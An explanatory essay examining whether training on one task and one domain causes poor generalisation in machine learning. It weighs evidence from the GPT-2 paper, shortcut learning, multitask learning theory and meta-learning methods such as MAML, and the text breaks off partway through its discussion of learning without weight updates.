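# Does training on one task and one domain cause poor generalisation, and do multitask learning and meta-learning cure it?

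## The claim and what it means

In machine learning, generalisation means success on inputs that were not in a system's training data. By the late 2010s, systems generalised well in a limited sense. A model trained on part of a photo collection would label the rest correctly, but it often failed on photos from elsewhere, and researchers still disagree about why. One explanation is that developers trained each system for a single task on data from a single source, and that training across many tasks and sources would cure the problem.

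*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, by Radford, Wu and colleagues, states that explanation most clearly. The 2019 paper introduced GPT-2, OpenAI's language model (a network that learns to predict the next word of a text). It describes machine-learning systems as "brittle and sensitive to slight changes in the data distribution". Developers usually build such systems by collecting examples of one task, training a model to imitate them, and testing it on further examples from the same collection. Radford and colleagues have a "suspicion" that training each system on one task with data from one domain is "a major contributor" to poor generalisation. This wording allows for other causes, and for the possibility that such training is not a cause at all. They also predict that, to make systems robust with the architectures of the day, developers will probably have to train them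 on many different tasks and domains and measure their performance just as widely. Someone who doubts that broad training helps can still accept the part about measurement.

This is a suspicion that the paper does not test. A test would need at least one comparison between models of the same size trained on more and less varied data. The paper's four models range from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and all four learned from the same collection of web pages.

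### Tasks, domains and kinds of training

A task is what a system must do, specified as a mapping from inputs to desired outputs or as a goal with a reward. One example is deciding whether a tissue slide shows a tumour. A domain is the source of the inputs, such as one hospital's slides. *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf, 2013) defines a domain more precisely as a joint probability distribution over inputs and correct outputs. By this definition, two hospitals are different domains if their slides look different or if tumours are more common in one of them, even though the task is the same. Narrow training means training on one task with data from one domain. Breadth is the number and variety of tasks and domains, not the amount of data.

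Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, describes a model that identifies land use from satellite images. The model was right on 55.3% of images from the Americas and 32.8% of those from Africa, even though its training set contained both regions. Koh and colleagues chose their datasets because the shifts lowered accuracy. They also list datasets where accuracy hardly changed, including product reviews across categories and street scenes across locations.

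A held-out domain is one that researchers use for testing but not for training. For example, they might train a tumour detector on slides from some hospitals and test it on slides from another. Similarly, for a held-out task, they might train a model on translation and question answering, then test it on summarisation.

Three kinds of training recur in this debate. Multitask learning trains one model on several tasks at once, with shared parameters. MQAN, a 2018 model, both translated and answered questions, for example, with the task stated in words as part of the input. In the notation of Radford and colleagues, a single-task model estimates p(output | input), and a general one has to estimate p(output | input, task), because the same English paragraph might need to be translated into French or summarised. Meta-learning trains a system on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from few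 examples. A system that has practised on the characters of many alphabets, for instance, should be able to learn an unfamiliar character from one drawing. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, gives the example of a version fine-tuned on Amazon reviews that writes a review to match a chosen star rating.

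Success at multitask learning mostly doesn't support the GPT-2 suspicion, because of how people measure that success. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compare the standard setups in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. In multitask learning, the test inputs come from the same sources as the training inputs. The only setup that tests on a source absent from training is the one they call domain generalisation.

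By 2019, nobody had tried multitask training on a wide range of tasks and datasets. Radford and colleagues count each pairing of a dataset with an objective as one training example for a general system. Systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of examples to learn anything that generalised, so multitask training might need as many pairs, but the two most ambitious multitask projects in language had 10 and 17. Building thousands of datasets by hand looked hopeless, so Radford and colleagues turned to web pages, where people translate, summarise and answer questions in passing.

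### Why the usual test misses the failure

Let D be the distribution from which a dataset comes. A classifier's true error on D is the probability that it mislabels a new example from D. Researchers can't compute this directly, so they estimate it by the fraction of test examples the classifier mislabels. This fraction is close to the true error if the test set is a large random sample from D and nobody used it to choose the model. The estimate applies only to D and implies nothing about the error on other distributions.

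In practice, the problem is shortcuts, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not in general. Suppose one hospital runs its suspicious slides through a scanner that leaves a bluish tint. A model could learn to treat the tint as a sign of tumour. A random split puts bluish tumour slides into the training and test sets in similar proportions, so the model scores well on both. A larger test set would make the score more precise, but it would still be misleading.

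Image classifiers can lose accuracy even on new test images collected to match the old ones. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten everyday classes. They drew about 2,000 new images from the same larger repository, matched the original keywords and followed the original labelling instructions. Of the 30 models they tested, widely used networks fell from about 93% to 85%, and the best one fell from 97% to 93%. Years of tuning against the old test set do not seem to explain the drop, because they should have hurt the newest models most, and those models lost the least. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports similar drops of 11 to 14 points on a rebuilt test set for ImageNet, a far larger photo collection.

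Radford and colleagues cite the CIFAR-10 study for the sensitivity to slight changes, but it fits their diagnosis a little awkwardly. The new pictures came from the same repository and carried the same ten labels. On any ordinary reading, neither the domain nor the task had changed, so some of the brittleness appears even within a single domain and task. The old test set overstated how good all the models were, but it was still useful for comparing them, since models that did better on it also did better on the new one, in nearly the same order.

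### The failures behind the suspicion

The GPT-2 paper cites three kinds of system that behaved erratically on varied inputs. These systems all date from before 2019, so the figures are historical.

The captioning evidence is the thinnest. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) shows three news photographs with captions from a neural network, one of them "an airplane is parked on the tarmac at an airport". It argues that in many such cases the network names the main objects correctly but misses the physical forces, the people's mental states or the causal relationships. The examples are selected, and the paper gives no error rate for them. It also attributes the mistakes to the network's lack of a causal model of the scene, rather than to training on one task and one domain.

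Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested models on SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs in which each answer is a stretch of the paragraph. They added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. They changed key words in the question, invented an answer of the right type, and combined the two into a statement, and crowdworkers then corrected the grammar. For example, when asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a strong model correctly answered John Elway. After they added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered Jeff Dean.

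Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which measures word overlap with the true answer, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. When the added text was instead whatever string of words most confused a model, grammatical or not, four models averaged 6.7. People's scores also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but this comparison needs care because the procedure kept the worst result from several candidate sentences, and people make occasional mistakes anyway. With a single randomly chosen sentence, people scored 89.2 and the sixteen models averaged about 47, which narrows the gap between them only slightly, from 43 points to about 42.

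The image evidence comes from Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They rendered 3D models of 30 objects, such as school buses and traffic lights, on a plain background. Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, labelled 83.23% of the ordinary views correctly. When the objects were placed in random positions and rotations, its median accuracy across objects was 3.09%. Rotating an object by about 8 degrees could be enough to make the classifier mislabel it. The result for random poses probably overstates the everyday danger, since they include buses upside down or far too close to the camera, and Alcorn and colleagues themselves call labelling arbitrary poses an ill-posed task. But they also found real photographs that fooled the classifier in the same way.

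Both teams then tried to fix the problem by training on the hard cases. Jia and Liang retrained one model with distracting sentences, and its score on such sentences rose from 34.8 to 70.4. When they moved the sentence to the front of the paragraph and used different fake answers, the retrained model scored 39.2, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. Alcorn and colleagues added odd poses to the training of an older classifier, AlexNet. Its error on random poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error on seven held-out objects was still 89.2%. In both studies, the extra training helped mainly with the kind of variation it included. Neither team added much variety, though, and Alcorn and colleagues acknowledge that many more objects might have helped.

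All of these systems were trained narrowly, as the suspicion predicts. But so was nearly every other system of the time, and without a broadly trained system for comparison, the failures can't show that narrowness was to blame. The researchers who documented them offered other explanations: missing causal models, tests that don't penalise reliance on superficial cues, and networks with no information about three dimensions. None of them blamed training on a single task. Only the complaint by Alcorn and colleagues that photographers favour certain views is close to the GPT-2 diagnosis, and it concerns a narrow domain.

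### What the evidence has to settle

The claim is that narrow training causes poor generalisation and that broad training gives a system ability beyond what it was trained on. Either part could be true without the other. Narrow training could be the cause even if the cure is impractical because it requires more tasks than anyone can assemble. Broad training could also help a good deal even if the underlying fault is a missing causal model.

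"Beyond" is also ambiguous, since it can mean a new domain, a new task, or both. For a model trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles, questions about hospital records are a new domain, summarising Wikipedia articles is a new task, and summarising hospital records is both. All the failures above involve old tasks in new domains, whereas the hope behind GPT-2 was largely about tasks it had not been trained to do. A result about new domains is therefore at most weak evidence about new tasks, and vice versa.

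GPT-2 had more than ten times the parameters of its predecessor, GPT, and, according to OpenAI, more than ten times the data, from a collection designed for diversity. If GPT-2 does better, the cause could be its size, the amount of data or the diversity of the data. Muandet and colleagues give a theoretical reason to separate the last two. They prove a bound on how far a classifier's expected error on new domains can differ from its training error. With N training domains and n examples in total, split evenly, the bound includes one term that scales with N/n (times a logarithm) and another that scales with 1/N. If each domain is a hospital, more slides from the same hospitals shrink only the N/n term, and reducing the 1/N term requires more hospitals. This is a worst-case result for one family of methods, and it assumes that the new domain comes from the same pool as the old ones, so it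 doesn't predict actual accuracies.

A clean experiment would hold the size of the model and the number of examples fixed. One model would train on 100,000 slides from a single hospital, another on 10,000 slides from each of ten hospitals, and both would be tested on slides from an eleventh. If the second model did better, the breadth of its training data would explain the difference, though the eleventh hospital might simply resemble one of the ten.

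Researchers who look at this evidence fall roughly into four camps. Some think breadth itself is the remedy, because with enough domains and tasks, shortcuts stop working and the model is left with general skill. Others think a system must also learn to learn, through training aimed at adapting quickly to unfamiliar tasks. A third group thinks breadth helps only because the training data then include more cases like the test cases. On this view, the retrained reading model, which did well on the sentences it was retrained on and poorly on the variant, is the normal result. A fourth group says that models trained for one task or domain do better at it than generalists, so the sensible response to a new hospital is to collect its slides.

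## The case that breadth is the remedy

An invented example shows why breadth might work. Suppose a classifier is trained to tell cows from camels using photos from a single source. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so the background alone gives the right answer 95% of the time. The animal's shape gives the right answer only 90% of the time, because some animals are half hidden or face the camera. A learner that keeps whichever feature makes fewer mistakes will use the background. It will score 95% on more photos from the same source but do badly on cows at the beach. Combining the two features doesn't help much, because if their errors are independent, the best combination still follows the background whenever they disagree.

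Suppose we add an equal number of photos from a second source, where the background predicts the correct label only 5% of the time. Across the pooled photos, the background is now right (95 + 5)/2 = 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Shape is still right 90% of the time, so the same learner switches to shape. Much of the appeal of breadth is that nobody has to notice the shortcut or design a defence against it.

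But if the background is right 90% of the time in the second source, its accuracy across both sources is 92.5% and the shortcut survives, even though the number of domains has doubled. With two sources of equal size, shape is the more accurate cue only if the background's accuracy in the second source is below 85%. Breadth therefore helps only where it varies the misleading feature, and the kind of new data matters more than the amount. If the background is right 5% of the time in the second source, that source has to supply only about 6% of the photos for shape to be more accurate. If the background is right 90% of the time, no number of extra photos is enough.

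### Shortcuts in real networks

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many apparently separate failures of neural networks come from shortcuts. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules fit these pictures: the object's shape, its position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Shape was the intended rule, but the network had no way to identify it from the training pictures. The network learned position, and its accuracy fell to chance on pictures where position no longer predicted the answer.

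More varied pictures would have stopped the network from relying on position, but so would a different design. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, can't use this shortcut. Breadth is more attractive when the shortcut is unknown, because researchers then can't design a network to prevent it.

According to Geirhos and colleagues, even large real-world datasets usually contain many shortcuts, and making a dataset several orders of magnitude bigger doesn't remove them. Deliberately varying the training data has worked better. Robots trained in simulation often fail in the real world because they have adapted to details of the simulator, and randomly changing colours, textures and lighting during training helps a lot. This fits the cow and camel arithmetic, since the engineers vary the features they don't want the robot to rely on.

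The example also assumes that the learner can't tell the two sources apart. Suppose every photo from the second source has a watermark. The classifier could then follow the background in unmarked photos and do the opposite in marked ones. It would be right 95% of the time on both sources, which is again more accurate than using shape. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did something similar. Its developers trained it on X-rays from several hospitals, and it learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with how common pneumonia was at each hospital, it made reasonably good predictions without learning much about pneumonia. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

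A defender of breadth can answer that the network needed scans from more hospitals. Learning a separate rule for each of a thousand hospitals is harder than learning one rule about lungs, and there are fewer scans to learn each separate rule from. This argument is plausible, but it depends on how easily the network can recognise a hospital. Geirhos and colleagues also say only that training on several domains can lead to the intended rule "under certain assumptions".

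They also write that the kind of pretraining used for GPT-2 and BERT, a Google language model, "did not resolve" shortcut learning. The study they cite found that BERT did better than chance on a set of arguments by detecting words such as "not". This is weaker evidence against breadth than it seems, because the cue was a quirk of that one dataset, and a broadly trained model can still pick up a shortcut from narrow data it sees later.

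### Learning several tasks at once

So far the task has stayed the same while the domains varied. Multitask learning varies the task. If L₁ to L_T are a model's errors on T tasks, training minimises a weighted sum:

L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_T L_T

The weights w set how much each task counts. In the simplest design, all the tasks share the early layers of a network and each has its own output. Each training step computes how to adjust the shared layers for each task, then applies the weighted sum of these adjustments. Features that serve several tasks are reinforced by each of them.

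With large datasets, developers often draw each batch from a single task instead of computing the whole sum at every step. The probability of drawing a task then acts as its weight. If one task has 900,000 examples and another has 100,000, sampling in proportion to size gives the larger task 90% of the steps. Equal sampling gives each task half, but it repeats the smaller dataset nine times as often as the larger one. A common compromise is to sample in proportion to the square root of the size, which here gives 75% and 25%. Two models trained on the same tasks can therefore get very different amounts of training on each one.

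Caruana's *Multitask Learning* (1997) gives the classic account of why related tasks help each other. Two tasks may depend on the same feature of the input, such as the position of a road's edge.

- If the labels of both tasks contain random errors, the network can average over the two sets of errors and learn the feature more accurately. Caruana calls this data amplification.
- A more accurate feature makes it easier to tell which parts of the input matter and which to ignore.
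- The feature may be easy to learn from one task and hard to learn from the other. The harder task can then use what the easier one has put in the shared layers, which Caruana calls eavesdropping.
- When a task has several possible solutions, training tends to settle on one that also suits the other tasks.

In one experiment, Caruana trained a network to predict which way to steer on a simulated road from a strip of 32 pixels. He trained a second network on the same strips to predict the steering direction and eight other things, including the number of lanes and the location of the road's edges. The second network's steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best single-task network and 27.7% lower than the single-task average. Both networks trained on the same images, so neither more images nor a new domain can explain the gain, though the second network had more labels.

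To test whether the content of the extra tasks mattered, Caruana shuffled their labels among the training examples. The network still had nine outputs, but eight were now unrelated to the image. The benefit disappeared, so the extra tasks have to be related to the main one.

The gains were smaller on medical data that other researchers had collected for another purpose. The network had to pick out pneumonia patients at low risk of dying, using only what doctors know before admission. Caruana trained it to also predict 35 laboratory results that become available later. Errors fell by about 6% to 12%, depending on how large a share of patients the network had to select, but only three of the five differences were statistically significant. In another experiment, which predicted what a robot would sense further along its path, multitask training cut the error by 10.9% at eight metres and raised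 it by 2.7% at one metre. The increase wasn't statistically significant, but Caruana suspected that hard tasks gain the most, possibly at the expense of easy ones.

These experiments support a narrower claim than the suspicion in the GPT-2 paper, because their training and test data came from the same sources. Extra tasks also affect shortcuts differently from extra domains. Suppose the cow and camel classifier must also trace each animal's outline. Its shared layers will contain good information about shape, so a rule based on shape becomes easier to learn. But the background still predicts the right answer 95% of the time in the training photos, and the part of the network that names the animal can keep using it. Only photos with different backgrounds make the shortcut less accurate. This is a reason to train on both more tasks and more domains, as the GPT-2 paper suggested.

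### A theorem about new tasks

Caruana's networks got better at tasks they had trained on. Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, proved that training on many tasks can also help with a task outside the training set. The theorem concerns a learner's bias, the set of rules it considers. A good set is large enough to contain the right rule and small enough for the learner to find that rule from a few examples. An expert normally chooses the set, but in Baxter's model the learner chooses it by trying many candidate sets on many tasks.

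The tasks come from a distribution Q, which gives the probability of meeting each possible task. The learner receives n tasks drawn from Q, with m examples of each. For a candidate set H, let êr(H) be the training error: find the rule in H that best fits each task's examples, and average the errors of those rules. Let er_Q(H) be the expected error of the best rule in H on a new task from Q. If n and m are large enough, then with high probability every candidate set satisfies

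er_Q(H) ≤ êr(H) + ε

where ε is a margin chosen in advance. In words, a set of rules that works well on enough training tasks will, on average, also contain a good rule for a new task from the same distribution.

Baxter then applied this to a small neural network in which all tasks share k features, computed with W adjustable weights. With n tasks, the number of examples needed per task grows like k + W/n. Ignoring constants, a network with 10 features and 10,000 weights needs about 10,010 examples to learn one task alone, but about 110 per task to learn 100 tasks together, because the examples needed to learn the features are spread across the tasks. This formula is an upper bound, so it doesn't prove on its own that single tasks need more examples, but Baxter also proved a lower bound of the same form for networks with yes-or-no features.

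The guarantee for new tasks requires much more breadth. The number of training tasks has to grow in proportion to W, so this example would need closer to 10,000 tasks than 100. The learner still needs about k examples of the new task to find the right rule within the set. Since the guarantee covers only the average error, the error on some new tasks may be much higher. If the expected error is 0.05, for instance, up to one new task in ten could have an error of 0.5 or more.

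The most important assumption in Baxter's theorem is that new tasks come from the same distribution Q as the training tasks, just as ordinary machine learning assumes that test examples resemble training examples. The assumption suits a case that Baxter describes, in which a system practised on 400 Japanese characters and then learned 2,600 others. The theorem gives no guarantee for a system that practised on characters and must now summarise a contract. Advocates of breadth can only try to make Q so wide that few useful tasks fall outside it.

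Researchers still use this theory to argue for generality. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose judging language models by their average performance over a distribution of tasks instead of by tests of intelligence. They claim that training on n tasks shrinks the bound on the generalisation error by a factor of about √n. But if each task comes with its own examples, n tasks also provide n times as much data, and the standard bound for a single task shrinks by the same factor when it has n times as many examples. So the claim doesn't show that adding tasks helps more than adding examples of one task.

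### Counting tasks, and a way round the count

Radford and colleagues make an informal argument similar to Baxter's. They count each dataset as one training example, like a single labelled photo for a classifier. By that count, the two largest multitask projects in language had trained their systems on only 10 and 17 examples, when hundreds or thousands might be needed.

If it is fair to compare tasks to training examples, multitask training may have produced only modest improvements by 2019 because it had used too few tasks. Those results would then be little evidence against the theory, just as a network's failure to learn much from 17 photos would be little reason to give up on image classification.

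The comparison is only an analogy, and nothing in the paper shows that a system needs as many tasks as it needs examples within a task. Training on one dataset may help a great deal with others, or hardly at all. Baxter's theory doesn't provide a usable number either. It doesn't cover networks like GPT-2, and with 1.5 billion parameters the same scaling would require a billion tasks or more, which mainly shows how loose such bounds are. The argument also made the suspicion hard to refute in 2019, because its defenders could blame any disappointing result on too few tasks. That excuse became weaker as later projects assembled far more tasks.

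Radford and colleagues relied on a property of text instead of building the missing datasets. A single sequence of words can contain a task, its input and its output, such as "Translate to French" followed by an English sentence and its French translation. To predict the French words well, a language model has to translate. A model that predicted all text perfectly would therefore perform every task that the text demonstrates, without anyone labelling the tasks. No model predicts perfectly in practice, but in preliminary experiments with neatly formatted tasks, large models did learn this way, though much more slowly than with explicit training.

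How well this works depends on how many demonstrations the text contains. Most earlier language models were trained on a single domain, such as news, Wikipedia or fiction. OpenAI instead collected web pages that users of the forum site Reddit had linked to, keeping only links with a score of at least three as a rough sign of quality. The resulting dataset, WebText, had about 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. In some passages, a writer quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English, which demonstrates translation even though no one chose the passage for that purpose. OpenAI hoped that text from enough different sources would demonstrate more tasks than hand-built datasets could.

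### What GPT-2 achieved

Radford and colleagues first tested their models on predicting text, the task the models were trained for, but in domains they were not specifically trained on. They compared the models with the best published results on eight standard datasets. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probability to the words that actually follow. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

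The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, beat the earlier best on seven of the eight datasets without any training on them. This was a striking success for a generalist. The five datasets scored by perplexity show how much it depended on size:

| Dataset | Earlier best | 117 million | 345 million | 762 million | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 99.8 | 35.13 | 15.60 | 10.87 | 8.63 |
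| WikiText-2 | 39.14 | 29.41 | 22.76 | 19.93 | 18.34 |
| Penn Treebank | 46.54 | 65.85 | 47.33 | 40.31 | 35.76 |
| WikiText-103 | 18.3 | 37.50 | 26.37 | 22.05 | 17.48 |
| One Billion Word | 21.8 | 75.20 | 55.72 | 44.58 | 42.16 |

All four models learned from the same varied text. On Penn Treebank, which is made of news text, the smallest model had a perplexity of 65.85, far worse than the earlier best of 46.54. On WikiText-103, made of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity was about twice the earlier best, and only the largest model beat that record. Varied text alone was therefore not enough to beat the earlier best on these two tests. The smallest model did beat the earlier best on WikiText-2, on LAMBADA's perplexity measure and on a test based on children's books, so varied text may have helped even at that size.

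The amount of data could also explain these smaller wins. Models trained on WikiText-2 or Penn Treebank had only one or two million words to learn from, whereas GPT-2 had 40 gigabytes of text. GPT-2 lost only on One Billion Word, the largest of the eight datasets. Radford and colleagues think this was partly because of the dataset's size and partly because its sentences had been shuffled, which destroys any connection between one sentence and the next.

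GPT-2's win on WikiText-103 may also depend on how the test text was prepared. The standard datasets contain formatting that is rare on the web, such as punctuation separated from words. Radford and colleagues wrote programs to undo this before testing, which they describe as a simple form of adaptation to the new domain. The programs improved GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points, more than its winning margin of 0.82 on WikiText-103. Overlap between the training and test data seems a less serious problem. On average, 3.2% of the eight-word sequences in the test sets also appeared in WebText, compared with 5.9% in the datasets' own training portions.

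The paper also tested GPT-2 on tasks other than predicting text, which matter more to the hope that a model can do things it wasn't trained to do. GPT-2 did best at answering questions about a passage. It scored 55, where people score about 89, and matched or beat three of four systems that had trained on more than 127,000 examples. It did this partly by using crude rules, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the passage. In summarising news articles, it barely did better than three sentences picked at random. Yet its score fell from 21.4 to 15.0 when the researchers removed the hint "TL;DR:" from the end of the article, so the hint did prompt the model to summarise.

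GPT-2 translated French into English poorly, scoring 11.5 on a standard measure where the best system trained without translated examples scored 33.5. But OpenAI had tried to remove pages in other languages from WebText, the model's training text, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained. GPT-2 also answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while the smallest model got no more than 1%. Later language models do far better on tasks of this kind. The 2019 results showed that a model could begin to perform a task that nobody had deliberately trained it on. They don't show that it could perform a task absent from its training text, because the approach relied on the web already containing demonstrations.

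The GPT-2 paper calls the model's capacity "essential" to this success, which fits its comparison of four models of different sizes. It has no similar comparison for the breadth of the training data. Training the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40 gigabytes of fiction alone, for example, would have shown how much of the gain came from variety.

### The same argument for reinforcement learning

In February 2026, Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the GPT-2 paper, extended the argument to reinforcement learning, in which a model acts and receives rewards for good results. By then, developers were using it as a second stage after training on text. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei says that this stage began with simple tasks such as mathematics contests, then moved to code, and is now moving to many other tasks. He expects generalisation to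 follow, as he says it did between GPT-1 and GPT-2. Ilya Sutskever, who also co-wrote the paper, had taken a contrary view in November 2025.

Amodei heads Anthropic, which trains models this way and sells them. He knows more about the results than most people, but he also has a commercial interest in the method. In the interview he says that models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gives no measurements.

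Patel asks Amodei why, if models generalise so well, companies now build environments, the artificial settings in which models practise, to teach them particular office programs. Amodei answers that Anthropic does not aim to cover every skill, just as training on text never aimed to cover every possible sentence. He recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and seeing it continue the pattern, roughly as a statistician would fit a line, though it had never seen that exact list. This explains the purpose of the method, but a developer who wanted only to cover more skills would also build more environments. Tests on tasks unlike any of the environments would help to distinguish generalisation from wider coverage.

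Amodei's historical comparison is partly right. He recalls, with some hesitation, that GPT-1 learned from fan fiction. Its training text was actually BooksCorpus, more than 7,000 unpublished books in genres such as adventure, fantasy and romance. That is still narrow compared with the web, so his main point holds. But GPT-2 was also far larger than GPT-1 and trained on far more text. In the same interview, Amodei lists computing power, the quantity of data and the length of training alongside a broad distribution of data as things that matter, and several of these increased together between the two models.

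The smallest WebText model allows the closest to a fair comparison with GPT-1, because the two were about the same size. If it had predicted unfamiliar kinds of text much better than GPT-1, size could not have been the reason, though the amount of training text could have been. Amodei says that OpenAI measured how well GPT-1 predicted other kinds of text and that GPT-1 generalised poorly. But the GPT-2 paper doesn't include those scores in its comparison on the eight datasets.

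## The case for training a system to learn, and how it fared

No training set covers every task, so a developer can instead train a system to learn new tasks quickly. An ordinary tumour detector trained on slides from fifty hospitals has to be accurate at the fifty-first straight away. A system trained to learn could first study ten labelled slides from the new hospital, and its developers would judge it by its accuracy afterwards. Advocates of meta-learning argue that a system meant for unforeseen tasks should practise learning from a few examples, because that is what it will have to do.

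Advocates of broad multitask training also expect it to help a system learn new tasks faster, but they disagree with advocates of meta-learning about whether developers have to train for this directly. The training score in meta-learning measures how quickly a system learns, whereas multitask training produces quick learning only as a by-product, if at all.

### A score taken after learning

Tasks are drawn from a distribution p(T), as in Baxter's theorem. For each training task, the system gets K examples to learn from and is scored by its error on other examples of the same task. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, describe this as treating entire tasks as training examples. Radford and colleagues later viewed datasets the same way. After training, the system is tested on held-out tasks.

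Let θ stand for the system's parameters and Lᵢ(θ) for its error on task i. Joint training on all the tasks looks for the θ that minimises

L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_T(θ)

Meta-learning minimises

L₁(θ₁′) + L₂(θ₂′) + … + L_T(θ_T′)

where θᵢ′ is what θ becomes after the system has learned from K examples of task i. The two formulas differ only in the prime marks, but they can favour quite different systems.

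Image experiments usually use tasks such as "5-way 1-shot" classification, in which the system gets one labelled picture of each of five classes and then has to sort new pictures into those classes. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. In MiniImageNet, a small benchmark taken from ImageNet, the training tasks use 64 classes and the test tasks use 24 different ones.

### How MAML works

Finn and colleagues' method, MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), looks for starting parameters from which a little ordinary training goes a long way. It runs one loop inside another:

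1. Draw a batch of tasks and give each task its own copy of θ.
2. In the inner loop, compute each copy's error on the K examples of its task, then take one or a few gradient steps, which are small changes to the parameters in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With one step of size α, θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ).
3. Measure the error of each adapted copy on fresh examples of its task.
4. In the outer loop, change the original θ to reduce the sum of those errors. Then discard the copies and start again.

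When a new task arrives after training, only the inner loop runs.

A model with a single parameter shows how the result differs from joint training. Suppose task A has the loss ½(θ − 0)², so its best value is 0, and task B has the loss ½·3(θ − 1)², so its best value is 1 and its loss rises three times as steeply. Joint training minimises the summed loss, whose slope, θ + 3(θ − 1), is zero at θ = 0.75. This is nearer to task B's best value because task B's loss rises more steeply.

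MAML minimises the summed loss after an inner step, here a single step of size 0.25. On task A the slope is θ, so the step removes a quarter of the distance to the best value. On task B the slope is 3(θ − 1), so the step removes three quarters of the distance. The losses after the step are therefore ½·0.5625·θ² and ½·0.1875·(θ − 1)², and their sum is smallest at θ = 0.25. This starting point is closer to task A's best value than to task B's because the step makes less progress on task A.

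| Starting point | Total loss before the step | Total loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0.75 (joint training) | 0.375 | 0.164 |
| θ = 0.25 (MAML) | 0.875 | 0.070 |

Before any learning, MAML's starting point gives more than twice the total loss of the other starting point, but after one step it gives less than half. After ten steps, the total loss is below 0.001 from either, so the choice hardly matters when there are plenty of examples and time.

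MAML's advantage also depends on the new task resembling the training tasks. Suppose a third task has the loss ½(θ − 1)². Its best value is 1, like task B's, but its slope is as gentle as task A's. After one step, its loss is 0.158 when starting from MAML's starting point and 0.018 when starting from the joint one. MAML does worse here because its starting point suited training tasks in which the one with its best value at 1 improved quickly, and the third task improves more slowly. MAML therefore depends on new tasks coming from the training distribution, just as Baxter's theorem does.

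The outer loop takes a lot of computation because it requires second derivatives to calculate how moving the starting point would move the end point. Finn and colleagues also tried leaving them out. In the one-parameter example, this shortcut settles at θ = 0.5, with a total loss after the step of 0.094, between the other two. On MiniImageNet, it made almost no difference to accuracy, which was 48.1% instead of 48.7% with one example per class and about 63.1% either way with five.

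### What MAML achieved in 2017

Finn and colleagues first tried MAML on sine waves of varying height and horizontal shift. Each task was to reproduce one wave from a few points. The network trained with MAML fitted a new wave well from five points. Even when all the points lay in one half of the input range, it could continue the wave into the other half. A network trained jointly on all the waves and then fine-tuned on the same points did badly.

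The setup of this comparison rather favours MAML. The joint network had to give one answer for each input, although the right answer depended on the wave and the network had no information about which wave it was. Still, the sine-wave result shows that joint training can produce a poor starting point when tasks conflict and the input doesn't identify the task.

The image results were more impressive. On MiniImageNet, with one example per class, MAML classified 48.7% of images correctly, compared with 28.9% for an ordinary network with fine-tuning and 43.6% for the best earlier meta-learning method. With five examples, MAML scored 63.1%, the fine-tuned network 49.8% and the best earlier meta-learning method 60.6%. With MAML, a simulated two-dimensional cheetah and a simulated four-legged robot also learned to run at a new speed or in a new direction within a few gradient steps. Ordinary pretraining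 on the same set of tasks was sometimes worse than starting from random parameters.

By 2017, meta-learning had beaten the obvious alternative on several kinds of problem. Later disputes were mostly about whether that alternative was a strong enough comparison, and whether new speeds and new classes of photo count as new tasks.

### Learning without changing the weights

Another family of methods replaces the inner loop of gradient steps with a network that receives the K examples and the new input together and outputs an answer. Training adjusts the network's weights on many tasks to make these answers more accurate. On a new task the weights stay fixed, so any learning has to happen in the activations, the temporary values the network computes from its input.

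Suppose each task is to multiply by some hidden number. The network is shown that 2 gives 6 and 4 gives 12, and must predict the output for 5. If the hidden number is 3 in every training task, the network can ignore the examples and just multiply by 3. It will make no errors in training but will fail on a task where the number is 7. If the number varies from task to task, the network can only find it from the examples, so training rewards using them. Here the variety of tasks teaches the network how to learn a new task from examples, which is a different benefit from giving it more knowledge.

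RL², a method from 2016, applies the idea to reinforcement learning. An agent plays the same game or level several times, and a recurrent network (one that carries information forward from step to step) keeps a record of its actions and rewards. Training rewards the agent for doing well across all the attempts, so exploring in an early attempt can improve the overall result. If the training works, the network's weights contain a learning procedure, which the network carries out when it runs on a new task.

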